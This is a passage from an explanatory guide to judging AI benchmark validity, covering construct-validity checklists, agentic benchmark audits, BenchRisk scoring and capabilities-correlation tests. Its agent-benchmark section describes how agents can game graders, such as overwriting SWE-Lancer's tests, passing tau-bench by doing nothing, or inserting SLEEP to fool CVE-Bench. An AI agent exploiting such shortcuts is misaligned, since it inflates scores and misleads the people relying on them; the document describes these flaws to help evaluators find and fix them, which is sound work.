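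The screener can check the paper to see whether they ran such tests. If they did not, the screener needs to run a small experiment, such as letting models retry badly formatted answers and comparing scores with and without the retries. This requires results for each item as well as average scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that unintended influences on a score can be seen only by examining individual items and how models respond to them.

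#### Construct a representative dataset for the task

The paper should describe the full range of tasks that the benchmark represents and how the developers chose items from it. Bean and colleagues recommend random sampling, or stratified sampling, which draws items from each category separately. They use AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators, to show the risk of reusing existing questions instead. AIME questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that reuses them would not predict how models handle larger numbers, which are harder for models.

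Judging item quality requires reading some of the items. A random sample of thirty is a good start, because if a tenth of all the items were faulty, the chance of the sample containing no faulty items would be only about 4%. Coverage is harder to judge by reading items. *BenchBrowser* (2026) presents a tool that searches many benchmarks for items relevant to a particular use, which helps users see what a benchmark leaves out. Measuring sensitivity to rewording requires an experiment unless the developers have already included reworded items.

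#### Acknowledge the limitations of reusing datasets

Developers who adapt an older dataset should say so, describe its weaknesses, explain their changes and report scores on both versions. A benchmark that reuses exam questions fails this check if its developers do none of this. Reviewers can usually judge this from the paper, though searching for a few items online is worthwhile in case the developers did not mention a source.

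Benchmarks often reuse earlier benchmarks or human exams, but the exact share is unclear. Bean and colleagues give 38.2% in their recommendations. Their results section gives 42.6% for earlier benchmarks alone, so the combined share must be at least that high.

Translating a benchmark is also a way of reusing it. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) applies the review's concerns about vague definitions, poor sampling and missing reliability checks to translated benchmarks used in place of tests written in the target language.

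#### Prepare for contamination

The checklist covers three precautions: testing for contamination, keeping some items unpublished, and checking whether the source material was already in common training data. A benchmark fails if its items come from old public web pages and the developers have kept none unpublished. The benchmark's paper shows which precautions the developers claim to have taken, but finding out whether a model has seen the items takes an experiment, such as comparing its scores on public and unpublished items.

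Outsiders cannot check some claims. For example, *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) proposes a form on which developers report their precautions, but acknowledges that outsiders cannot verify the answers. Readers can easily see what a developer has not reported, but the form does not prevent false answers.

#### Use statistical methods to compare models

The paper should state the number of items, explain why that number is large enough to detect the differences that matter, and give an uncertainty estimate for every main score. A ranking of models one point apart with no error bars fails this check. A screener can judge this from the paper alone, and can often roughly estimate the uncertainty from the number of items without running a model.

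When a benchmark depends on human ratings, its developers should also describe the raters and preserve their disagreements in the metric. For example, people from different groups may disagree about whether a sentence is offensive, and a single "correct" label hides that disagreement.

#### Conduct an error analysis

Developers should sort models' wrong answers by cause. If most errors show a weakness in the phenomenon the benchmark is meant to measure, raising the score will probably require improving that phenomenon. If most come from ambiguous questions or formatting, the score can rise without that improvement. This check gives a more direct hint about transfer than the other seven.

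A paper with no error analysis fails this check, but the screener can do a rough analysis by running one or two models and reading perhaps 50 wrong answers. This shows what mistakes current models make, but later models may make different ones.

#### Justify construct validity

The paper should explain why these tasks and this metric suit the definition, how they relate to real applications, and how the benchmark differs from existing ones. It should also describe trade-offs, such as multiple-choice questions being easy to score but also easier to game. A paper fails this check if it only says that its benchmark is bigger or harder than earlier ones.

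A reader can tell from the paper whether there is an argument linking the claim to the task, but not whether that argument is right. *Gold vs. Translation* cites a study by Alaa and colleagues in which high scores on medical exam benchmarks did not predict performance on real clinical records. A medical exam benchmark could have this problem even with an excellent written rationale.

### GSM8K as a worked example

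Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K because it is widely used and shows simple ways to meet many of them, though not all. They do not grade GSM8K on each recommendation, so the last column of this table is an interpretation of their comments.

| Recommendation | What GSM8K's developers did | What was missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Described school mathematics problems that probe informal reasoning, and named reading comprehension and logical reasoning as sources of difficulty | The relative importance of the two skills | Partly met |
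| Measure only the phenomenon | Used a simple answer format and gave their own model a calculator | A calculator in the benchmark itself, or answers in the form of expressions for the scoring software to evaluate | Partly met |
| Representative dataset | Gave question writers varied starting prompts and had people check reliability | Reworded questions | Partly met |
| Reused datasets | Wrote the questions from scratch | Nothing | Met |
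| Contamination | No precautions noted | A canary string and a reserve of unpublished items | Failed |
| Statistical methods | Used a large sample and reported repeated runs with standard deviations | Nothing | Met |
| Error analysis | None | The whole analysis | Failed |
| Justify validity | Compared the dataset with earlier ones on quality and scale | A discussion of how mathematics problems relate to logical reasoning in general | Partly met |

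On this reading, GSM8K fully meets only two of the eight recommendations, yet the reviewers call it generally valid for grade-school mathematics. The checklist has no formula for turning items into a verdict, so the screener has to decide which gaps matter for the claim. The missing discussion of logical reasoning is a serious gap for a claim about reasoning in general but hardly matters for one about school mathematics. BetterBench, which does have a formula, ranked GSM8K's design 22nd out of 24. That ranking is compatible with the reviewers' verdict because BetterBench compares benchmarks on general good practice and does not assess whether a particular claim is valid.

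Bean and colleagues conclude that contamination has probably raised GSM8K scores over time, and that this may have been partly avoidable. "Partly" seems right, since a canary string works only if companies filter for it. A reserve of unpublished questions would not have kept the published ones out of training data, but testers could have used it to measure the effect. Researchers later had to write a new set of questions to do this. The missing error analysis was also a lost opportunity, since other researchers later sorted GSM8K errors into types, which helped them find better ways of prompting models.

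### How researchers used the checklist in 2026

*CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026) draws on the recommendations to criticise earlier benchmarks and build a narrower one. The new benchmark tests whether a search system can find a legal passage that makes sense only together with another passage. One query asks whose costs are reimbursed if an officer fails to complete training through the officer's own fault. The passage with the answer says only that the police are reimbursed "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)", so the system also needs paragraph 4(1) to recognise that the passage is relevant.

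Earlier benchmarks meant to test the use of context often reused old questions without showing that they required it. Jalocha and Michelsen defined one kind of context, legal cross-references, and removed queries that a search system could answer without it. They read a random sample of the remaining queries and found that about 80% worked as intended, which suggests that about 20% of the benchmark's items do not test what they should. Few benchmark papers give users such an estimate.

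The best systems placed the correct passage among their top ten results for 55% of the Danish queries and 59% of the Polish ones. These systems use a language model to add a short explanation to each passage before the search, and the error analysis found that most of the remaining errors came from those explanations. A higher score may therefore reflect a better language model rather than better search.

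Others have cited the review without going as far. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark to help the German public sector choose language models, cites both the recommendations and BetterBench to argue that its tasks must reflect the needs of public administration. Neither project shows that benchmarks built with the checklist transfer better than others, which would require comparing them over time with benchmarks built without it.

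### Limits and objections

The review covers only papers from leading conferences, so its percentages may not apply to benchmarks published in specialised journals or released by companies without peer review. The checklist can still be used on those benchmarks, but a company that publishes only a blog post may not provide enough information to answer many of the items.

A bigger limitation is that developers can meet many items by discussing a problem without solving it. Roughly half of the 27 require only a written statement. Even items that require an experiment don't specify what result would be acceptable. Developers who report that formatting causes half of all errors have still met the item on format constraints, so a screener has to read the results as well as check that each item was met.

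For the same reason, the review cannot support the strongest conclusions people have drawn from it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites the review's figures on definitions and missing evidence, and concludes that many benchmarks are "largely useless, misleading, and guilty of overselling claims". Bean and colleagues also go too far when they write in their online summary that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters". The reviewers counted papers that failed to make a case for validity, but whether a paper makes a good case doesn't determine whether its benchmark is valid.

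Other critics object to the checklist format. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) treats validity as a cumulative argument from several kinds of evidence, so no single test can establish it. *EvalSafetyGap* adds that a poor measure of a broad ability may still be useful for detecting the effect of a change to a model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) holds that researchers need to apply formal measurement models to benchmark results, which requires scores as well as documents. These objections are reasonable, but the checklist is still useful for screening because it lists places to look for evidence, most of which anyone with the paper and the items can check.

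Experiments can also be inconclusive. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) examined attempts to test the validity of five benchmarks, including BBQ and TruthfulQA, on two models each. Of the ten benchmark-model pairs, three were ineligible for the audit, three used an unvalidated scoring method, two failed other checks and two gave only exploratory results. None supported a conclusion about whether the benchmark was valid. If a screener's own experiment is inconclusive, the item should stay marked as unknown rather than as a pass or a fail.

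## Checking agent tasks and ranking failure risks

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by running code or changing a booking in a database. The general checklists still apply to tests of agents, but they were written mainly for questions and answers. An agent test also includes an environment that the agent can alter, and a simple answer key can't fully describe the outcome, such as a software patch or an edited database.

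Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, name two conditions that must both hold for a score to be evidence of the skill being tested. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has that skill. A shortcut breaks this condition, and so does a bug that makes the task impossible. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task.

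### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist (ABC). It has 10 items on task validity, 20 on outcome validity and 13 on reporting. A benchmark gets one point for each item it satisfies, and assessors average the points over the items that apply.

For task validity, an assessor checks that the prompt names the versions of the tools, that outside services stay available, and that the run stops if they don't. The environment should reset between tasks, stay the same after release and keep the answers out of the agent's reach. Developers can supply a script that completes every task to show that all of them are solvable. They should also look at odd results in trial runs. If agents fail easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on hard tasks, they may have found a shortcut.

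The outcome items depend on the type of grader. If the grader searches replies for a correct phrase, the assessor checks whether an agent could pass by listing every possible answer. If it runs tests on code, the tests should cover unusual inputs. If it compares the final state of a system with the expected one, it should also detect changes the agent should not have made. If the grader is another language model, someone should have measured how often it agrees with people.

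The reporting items include private test data, confidence intervals, human performance and the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

#### What the audits found

Zhu and colleagues audited ten open-source benchmarks, most of which large AI companies used between January 2024 and March 2025. Seven failed at least one item on task validity, seven failed at least one on outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. Only Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, met every applicable item for both task and outcome validity.

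The counts make some benchmarks look worse than they are. MLE-bench, which has agents enter machine-learning competitions, is one of the seven with a task problem only because its prompt omits the versions of tools such as Python. The measured errors are more informative:

| Benchmark | Agent's job | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | freelance programming | agents can overwrite the tests | 100% without solving any task |
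| tau-bench, airline tasks | customer service | some tasks need no action or reply | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
| KernelBench | code for graphics chips | tests vary the numbers but not their arrangement | correctness 31 points too high |
| WebArena | using websites | grader accepts padded or empty answers | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | operating a computer | changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

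*Errors reported by Zhu and colleagues. Their audit also covered SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs.*

The OSWorld figure is probably an upper limit. Thirteen of the 46 tasks (28%) were broken, but the loss is that large only if the agent would have solved all of them. Still, anyone reading the code could have seen from the start that the grader relied on live web pages, which was the underlying weakness.

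SWE-Lancer's flaw took more work to find. Its tests are stored in a password-protected ZIP file, but without the password an agent can still list the files inside and replace each test with one that always passes.

These audits are not an independent test of ABC, because several of its items come from the same benchmarks, according to the sources Zhu and colleagues list. The rule against trivial correct states comes from tau-bench, and the rule about isolating the answers draws on SWE-Lancer. The audit is also inconsistent in places. In the main text, Zhu and colleagues fault WebArena for not validating its language-model judge, but in the detailed assessment they give it the point for doing so. Inconsistencies like this make a second assessor worthwhile here too.

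#### How doing nothing passes tau-bench

In tau-bench, an agent works in customer service for an airline or a shop. It talks to users, looks up records and follows the company's rules. The grader compares the final database with the expected one, and on some tasks it also checks the agent's replies for required text.

Suppose a customer wants to cancel a non-refundable flight and get the money back. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and refuse. The database should therefore stay unchanged, and the task doesn't require the agent's replies to include any particular text. An agent that quits immediately also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes.

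An agent that does nothing passes about 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, it beats an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 35%. A further 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks require the reply to include text that is already in the database, and the grader accepts that text anywhere in the reply. An agent that prints the whole database therefore scores 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks.

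Zhu and colleagues describe this as overestimating performance by 38%, but that is the score of an empty agent, and the error for a real one may be much smaller. An agent that reads the ticket rules and refuses for the right reason deserves its pass, but the total score doesn't distinguish that pass from an empty agent's. A score of 35% could come from an agent that completed none of the solvable tasks, or from one that completed 56% of them (35 out of 62) and failed all the others. Separate scores for the solvable tasks and the rest would help.

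Which condition the flaw breaks is also debatable. The paper's introduction uses tau-bench as an example of poor task validity, but the detailed audit passes it on all ten task items and attributes the flaw to the grader. Either way, a screener can find the flaw by running one agent that does nothing and another that outputs everything it can read. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, came with a baseline that Zhu and colleagues accepted as a trivial agent.

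#### How far errors in the answer key matter

ABC also asks developers to estimate the effect of flaws they cannot remove. Zhu and colleagues demonstrate this on BIRD, where agents turn plain-language questions into database queries. A check of about 500 tasks had found that 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. If e is this error rate and p₀ is the measured success rate, they estimate the true rate as

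p = e + (1 − 2e) × p₀

For the top system, which scored 74.9%, this gives about 69%, with a confidence interval from 66.8% to 71.4%. Its true rank could be anywhere from first to 13th.

The formula treats a pass and a fail as equally likely to be wrong. That is implausible for weak systems, which mostly fail because their queries are bad. T5-Base, a small older model, scored 6.3%, but its estimated interval is 14.6% to 18.4%, well above that score. The calculation is a useful warning against trusting close rankings but a poor way to correct individual scores.

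#### Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit real security flaws in web applications. Zhu is also first author on the paper that introduced it, so the team could fix the problems they found in the benchmark.

One error in CVE-Bench involved an attack that extracts information from a database by timing its replies. The attacker tells the database to pause if a guess is true, then sees whether the reply is slow. The grader checked only whether the pause command, SLEEP, appeared in the database log, so agents could pass by putting it anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it. This raised measured performance by 32.5%.

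In another attack, the agent had to trick the web application into contacting a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether something had contacted the server, and the agent could contact it directly because it was on the same network. The team found the bug when agents kept passing in trial runs. After they blocked the agent's direct access, success rates fell by 10%.

The overall improvement of 33% given in the paper's abstract is apparently the first figure rounded up, not a total for both repairs. The case is good evidence that ABC can help developers who know their own code, but it shows less about what an outsider would find in the time available before adoption.

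Newer general guidance may not fill the gap. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) combines 730 recommendations from 52 studies into one framework, but leaves out agent testing because best practices for it are only starting to emerge.

### Scoring risks with BenchRisk

ABC gives every item equal weight, however serious. SWE-Lancer meets eight of the ten task items and WebArena only four, yet SWE-Lancer is the one where an agent can score 100% by cheating.

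McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, try to account for such differences. Their tool, BenchRisk, adapts a method that the US standards institute NIST uses for information security. BenchRisk lists 57 failure modes, which are ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a real decision, and 196 mitigations that make these failures less likely or less harmful.

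Each failure mode has a severity from 0 to 1. Its likelihood starts at 1, the worst case, and risk is severity times likelihood. Every mitigation removes a fraction of the severity or likelihood that remains, so for a failure mode of severity s,

risk removed = s − s × (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂) × …

where m₁, m₂ and so on are the fractions.

One failure mode is that model developers can run the benchmark as often as they like, which lets them tune their models to it. This failure mode has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, restricts these runs, and McGregor and colleagues judge that this removes 0.7 of the likelihood. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate gets 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, has no such restriction and gets 0 points.

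Counting criteria can give the opposite ranking. If benchmark A takes two precautions against a minor problem of severity 0.2, and each halves the problem's likelihood, A removes 0.15 of risk. If benchmark B takes only AILuminate's precaution, it removes 0.56. A meets two criteria and B meets one, but B removes nearly four times as much risk.

BenchRisk also gives credit for different solutions to the same problem. For example, developers can cheat by building a benchmark's grader into their product and using it to filter answers. AILuminate earns 0.7 points for keeping its grader secret. WinoGrande would fail a checklist that required secrecy, but it earns 0.8 points from BenchRisk because its grader is just a list of correct answers, which nobody has a legitimate reason to build into a product.

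#### Results for 26 benchmarks

McGregor and colleagues add up the risk removed in each of five areas and convert each total to a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means a benchmark has dealt with all known risk. Two of the areas are longevity, which is how well a benchmark stays useful over time, and intelligibility, which is how well users can understand its results.

| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
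|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| BBQ | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 | 49 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 | 43 |
| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 | 40 |
| TruthfulQA | 0 | 42 | 31 | 79 | 37 | 38 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 41 | 17 | 60 | 34 | 31 |

*Selected BenchRisk scores from McGregor and colleagues.*

They also report each benchmark's lowest score, which matters because a high score in one area can't make up for a failure in another. BBQ's consistency, for example, won't help a user whose model has trained on its published questions. Twenty-four of the 26 benchmarks scored 28 or less for longevity, mostly because academics publish their data so that others can repeat the work.

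GPQA's BetterBench score was twice MMLU's, but their BenchRisk scores are almost equal. McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two systems' scores and suggest that the systems measure different things. They compared so few benchmarks that they could easily have missed a moderate relationship, but the two systems do score openness differently. BetterBench gives credit for accessible data, which BenchRisk counts as a threat to a benchmark's longevity.

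ABC also favours openness. In their ABC audits, Zhu and colleagues could find the flaws in tau-bench and SWE-Lancer because the code was public. A secret benchmark may last longer, but prospective users have to trust its developers or arrange a confidential audit.

#### How much to trust the numbers

The severities and fractions are expert estimates, and nobody has shown that benchmarks with high scores mislead people less often. McGregor and colleagues compared longevity scores with the pace of progress on seven benchmarks, but they consider that sample far too small to support conclusions. Progress was slowest on the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that test the ability to learn new skills, which had the second-highest longevity score. Its creators now suspect that about 10,000 evaluations over four years led to overfitting. The closest existing failure mode covered only unlimited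 runs, so McGregor and colleagues proposed a new one.

Raters also differ. When five raters scored BBQ separately, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.53.

AILuminate's first place calls for particular caution because the benchmark shares at least one author with BenchRisk, and BenchRisk's list of failure modes began with problems found while building AILuminate and its predecessor. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour early entries. They also plan to let developers score their own benchmarks without submitting evidence, which is risky if a regulator or customer will use the result.

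BenchRisk doesn't yet cover the problems specific to agent benchmarks that run a simulator, such as MACHIAVELLI, which uses text adventures. A screener can use BenchRisk to judge secrecy, coverage and presentation, but still needs ABC to check the environment and the grader.

### Starting from the intended use

Both tools mostly look for faults in a finished benchmark. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) starts with how someone wants to use the score. Its framework, Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design, adapts a method for designing school tests that treats a test as a way of collecting evidence about a student's abilities.

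An assessor fills in a worksheet of 20 questions. Two cover which systems the benchmark is for, who will use the results and how. The other 18 cover six design choices: the capability to test, the test items, how each model receives them, how items are selected, how each response is scored and how those scores are combined. For each choice, the assessor records what the developers did, why they did it and what evidence supports that reason.

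Some of this overlaps with Bean and colleagues' checklist, but several questions do not. How does the capability relate to the decision users will make? Could the systems being tested have this capability at all? Do the instructions put any of the compared models at a disadvantage? Why does the chosen method of combining item scores, usually averaging, capture the capability?

These questions would help an airline that is considering tau-bench before letting an agent handle refunds. An assessor who had to explain how an unchanged database shows that an agent knows the refund rules could spot the grader's flaw without running an agent. The airline may also care much more about improper refunds than about unfinished bookings, but a single success rate counts both equally. The question about averaging raises this problem, which would remain even with a perfect grader.

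Liu and colleagues tried the worksheet on three language benchmarks, BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM. HELM reuses BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions, to measure social bias among other things, but they found no explanation of why those questions suit that purpose. HELM also measures bias by counting words associated with demographic groups and comparing the counts with an equal split. Its developers describe this method clearly but give little reason for choosing an equal split as the standard, a gap that a checklist requiring only a description would miss.

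In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from a broad concept to an instrument for measuring it, without first defining precisely what they want to measure. They treat the broad concept, the precise definition, the instrument and the individual measurements as separate levels.

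An agent benchmark can be well built and still test the wrong thing. *Measurement Without Validity* cites work by Meimandi and colleagues, which found that agent evaluations systematically fail to support the productivity claims based on them because of the dimensions they measure. Secure tests and a correct grader would not solve that problem.

The worksheet has no score or pass mark, so two assessors could read the same answers and reach different decisions. Liu and colleagues filled it in using only the papers that introduced the three benchmarks, and they have not yet studied how well the worksheet helps developers and users. They also warn that gathering the evidence can be expensive and that people may treat the worksheet as just another checklist.

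## Statistical tests to run before adoption

A safety benchmark can have a clear definition, a secure grader and a completed worksheet, and still rank models in the same order as a test of general knowledge. Checking for this requires model scores. The more elaborate statistical tests need dozens of models, but two useful ones need little more than the benchmark's items and some arithmetic.

### The capabilities correlation

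*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measures how strongly scores on safety benchmarks correlate with models' general ability. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which a developer can do by training a larger model and advertising the higher safety score that comes with it.

They call their measure the capabilities correlation. A screener can calculate it in five steps:

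1. Collect the scores of the same models on several capability benchmarks, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most.
4. Apply those weights to each model's standardised scores and add up the results to get its capabilities score.
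5. Arrange the safety scores so that higher means safer, and calculate their Spearman (rank) correlation with the capabilities scores.

Take five invented models with scores on two capability tests and two safety tests:

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Maths, standardised | Knowledge, standardised | Capabilities score | Truthfulness test | Refusal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2.1 | 55 | 70 |
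| B | 40 | 65 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 70 | 90 |
| C | 50 | 55 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 60 | 80 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 65 | 60 |
| E | 80 | 75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 85 | 75 |

The maths scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, so model A's 20 becomes −1.5. With only two capability tests that correlate positively, the first component always weights them equally, at 1/√2 or about 0.71 each. Model A's capabilities score is therefore 0.71 × (−1.5 − 1.5), or about −2.1. The two tests correlate at 0.85, so the component accounts for (1 + 0.85)/2 = 92.5% of the variance. With more tests, standard software calculates the weights.

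If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, m is the number of models and there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (m × (m² − 1))

The truthfulness test ranks the models in the same order as the capabilities score, except that B and D are swapped. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For the refusal test, the squared differences add up to 22, so ρ = −0.1. A screener would suspect from these results that the truthfulness test mostly measures general ability, but five models are far too few to settle it.

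Ren and colleagues used 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They analysed 26 chat models, tuned to hold conversations and follow instructions, separately from 27 base models without that tuning. The first component explained 70.8% of the variance in scores among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models. Across the chat models, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was 0.675, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capabilities about as strongly looks much like another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues count a correlation below 0.40 as low.

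#### Which benchmarks follow general ability

By this measure, around half the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general ability. The paper prints the values as percentages, so the 0.787 for MT-Bench appears as 78.7%.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | quality of conversation, judged by a language model | 0.787 | 0.642 |
| Chatbot Arena | people's votes between two anonymous models | 0.621 | not tested |
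| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 | 0.697 |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 0.822 | 0.703 |
| MACHIAVELLI, utility score | harmful behaviour in text adventures | −0.499 | −0.483 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.668 | −0.656 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | stereotypes, when the answer is unknown | −0.373 | 0.308 |
| BBQ, disambiguated questions | the same, when the text gives the answer | 0.768 | 0.836 |
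| CrowS-Pairs | preference for stereotyped sentences | 0.285 | −0.316 |
| Discrim-Eval | group differences in decisions such as loans | 0.332 | 0.141 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.875 | −0.925 |

*Capabilities correlations from Ren and colleagues. Higher scores mean safer behaviour, so a negative value means that more capable models looked less safe.*

Ren and colleagues treat a negative correlation with capability as desirable in a benchmark, because nobody can raise the score just by building a more capable model. That makes sense if the concern is misleading advertising, but for construct validity the size of the correlation matters too. At −0.875, WMDP's biosecurity score is close to an inverted knowledge test, which is roughly what its designers wanted. Anyone who read it as a measure of a model's good intentions would be badly misled. For this reason,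 Desai and colleagues ignore the sign when they test whether a benchmark belongs with a different concept.

Ren and colleagues also write that the results generally don't change much for base models. That is true of MT-Bench and ETHICS, but among the bias tests, CrowS-Pairs and the ambiguous half of BBQ both change sign. The figure for resistance to jailbreaks written by people (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) is −0.314 for chat models and −0.792 for base models. A screener should therefore use the kind of model that the benchmark will compare.

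The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of task. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, which Ren and colleagues split into two terms: the calibration error, and the average of p × (1 − p) over levels of confidence, where p is the share of answers that are right at each level. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.24 and the second has a better (lower) score of 0.09. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy across chat models answering MMLU questions, compared with 0.201 for a metric based on the calibration error alone.

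#### How many models are enough

A correlation across 26 models is imprecise. For a measured correlation of 0.40, the cut-off for "low", a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.7. Even this interval is too narrow, because the approximation assumes unrelated models, and eight of the 26 chat models were different sizes of Qwen-1.5. A screener would need about 47 unrelated models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40.

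Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how correlations based on few models can mislead. They ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. After seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and recognising harmless behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64. After 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

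### Whether argument can replace measurement

For most of the research areas they cover, Ren and colleagues list arguments for and against treating progress in the area as separate from general ability. They conclude that such arguments predict the measured correlations poorly. Their best evidence comes from adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to trip it up. ANLI, a set of questions people wrote to fool earlier models, had a capabilities correlation of 0.815. For GCG, an automated method that adds a disruptive string of characters to a harmful request, the correlation was −0.284. The same arguments for treating robustness as separate from general ability would apply to both.

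AdvGLUE's design can mislead in the same way, because adding typos and other traps to questions from GLUE makes it look like a test of robustness. The traps did not make the benchmark any more distinct from general ability. Its correlation with general ability was 0.655, compared with 0.617 for the original GLUE questions.

This is good evidence for measuring correlations, but weaker evidence that argument is useless, because nobody wrote down predictions before seeing the results. Some of Ren and colleagues' own arguments succeed. They skip the debate over WMDP because a test of suppressed knowledge "obviously" has a negative correlation with capability, and the measured correlation is negative. They also suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge follow general ability and scores on tests of moral behaviour don't. This fits the results for ETHICS, MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy, although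 they warn against relying on the distinction. Arguments about what a model needs to earn credit on a particular item seem to work better than arguments about a whole field, and a screener can use them to decide which correlations to measure first.

### What the correlation can and cannot show

Some safety properties may really improve as models become more capable. A model that knows more probably repeats fewer misconceptions, so a truthfulness benchmark should correlate with general ability. Ren and colleagues accept this and argue that safety researchers should then leave the property to ordinary progress and work on problems that progress won't solve.

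That reply makes more sense for someone funding research than for someone choosing a model. A hospital that wants the chatbot least likely to repeat medical myths may not care whether its accuracy comes from better safety training or a bigger model. The correlation is relevant to the narrower claim that a higher score reflects safety work and not just greater ability.

nostalgebraist, commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a LessWrong post about the paper, suggested that slope may matter more than correlation. Slope here means how far the score rises as capability increases. Suppose two safety scores both correlate at 0.9 with capability. Between the weakest and the strongest model, one rises from 40% to 80% and the other from 61% to 63%. Only the first would help much in advertising a bigger model as a safer one. A rank correlation doesn't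 reflect this difference because it ignores how far apart the scores are.

The post's first author, adamk, replied that the team used correlations to have one standard measure for all benchmarks, and largely agreed about the second kind of case. If scores hardly vary between models, targeted safety work will usually stand out, though adamk noted that it doesn't always. A screener can cover both points by reporting the range of scores next to the correlation.

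Another commenter, shash42, pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two could rise together without either causing the other. Someone could also lower the correlation on purpose by including more models with extra safety training. In reply, adamk agreed that the correlation depends on the models and capability benchmarks chosen and does not show causation, and recommended comparing models that had similar training. The post adds that TruthfulQA seemed to follow scale less closely among weaker models, and that sycophancy may also come to follow scale more closely as models improve. A correlation that is low when a benchmark is adopted may therefore rise later.

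Ren and colleagues write that a benchmark's low correlation with ability reveals little about its quality. A benchmark that gave models random scores would have a correlation near zero, and ordinary noise also lowers the correlation, though by less. Under a standard formula, the measured correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the benchmark's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that is not noise. If a safety benchmark's true correlation with ability is 0.8 but its reliability is only 0.2, the measured correlation will be about 0.36, which counts as low.

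A low figure is therefore a reason to check whether the benchmark agrees with another test of the same property. Wang and colleagues did this for AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. After adjusting for MMLU and GPQA scores, they found that AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of jailbreak resistance, though the interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. They take this as evidence that both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, but not that either measures safety in general.

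### Results on newer models

The strongest chat models in the 2024 analysis were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B. Ren and colleagues left out most closed models because of technical obstacles, but calculated a capabilities score for GPT-4o, which was clearly ahead of the rest. It got 100% on one of the 12 capability benchmarks and more than 90% on three others. Anyone repeating the analysis today needs harder capability benchmarks, or the best models will all have nearly the same score.

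Later studies support a dominant general component in capability scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten capability benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) estimated the abilities of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, where one factor fitted badly and explained only 47% of the variance. The final model used three factors, which explained 77%, although a different version of the statistical check used to choose the number of factors would have kept two. Either way, it is hard to justify treating the eight scores as measures of a single property called "safety".

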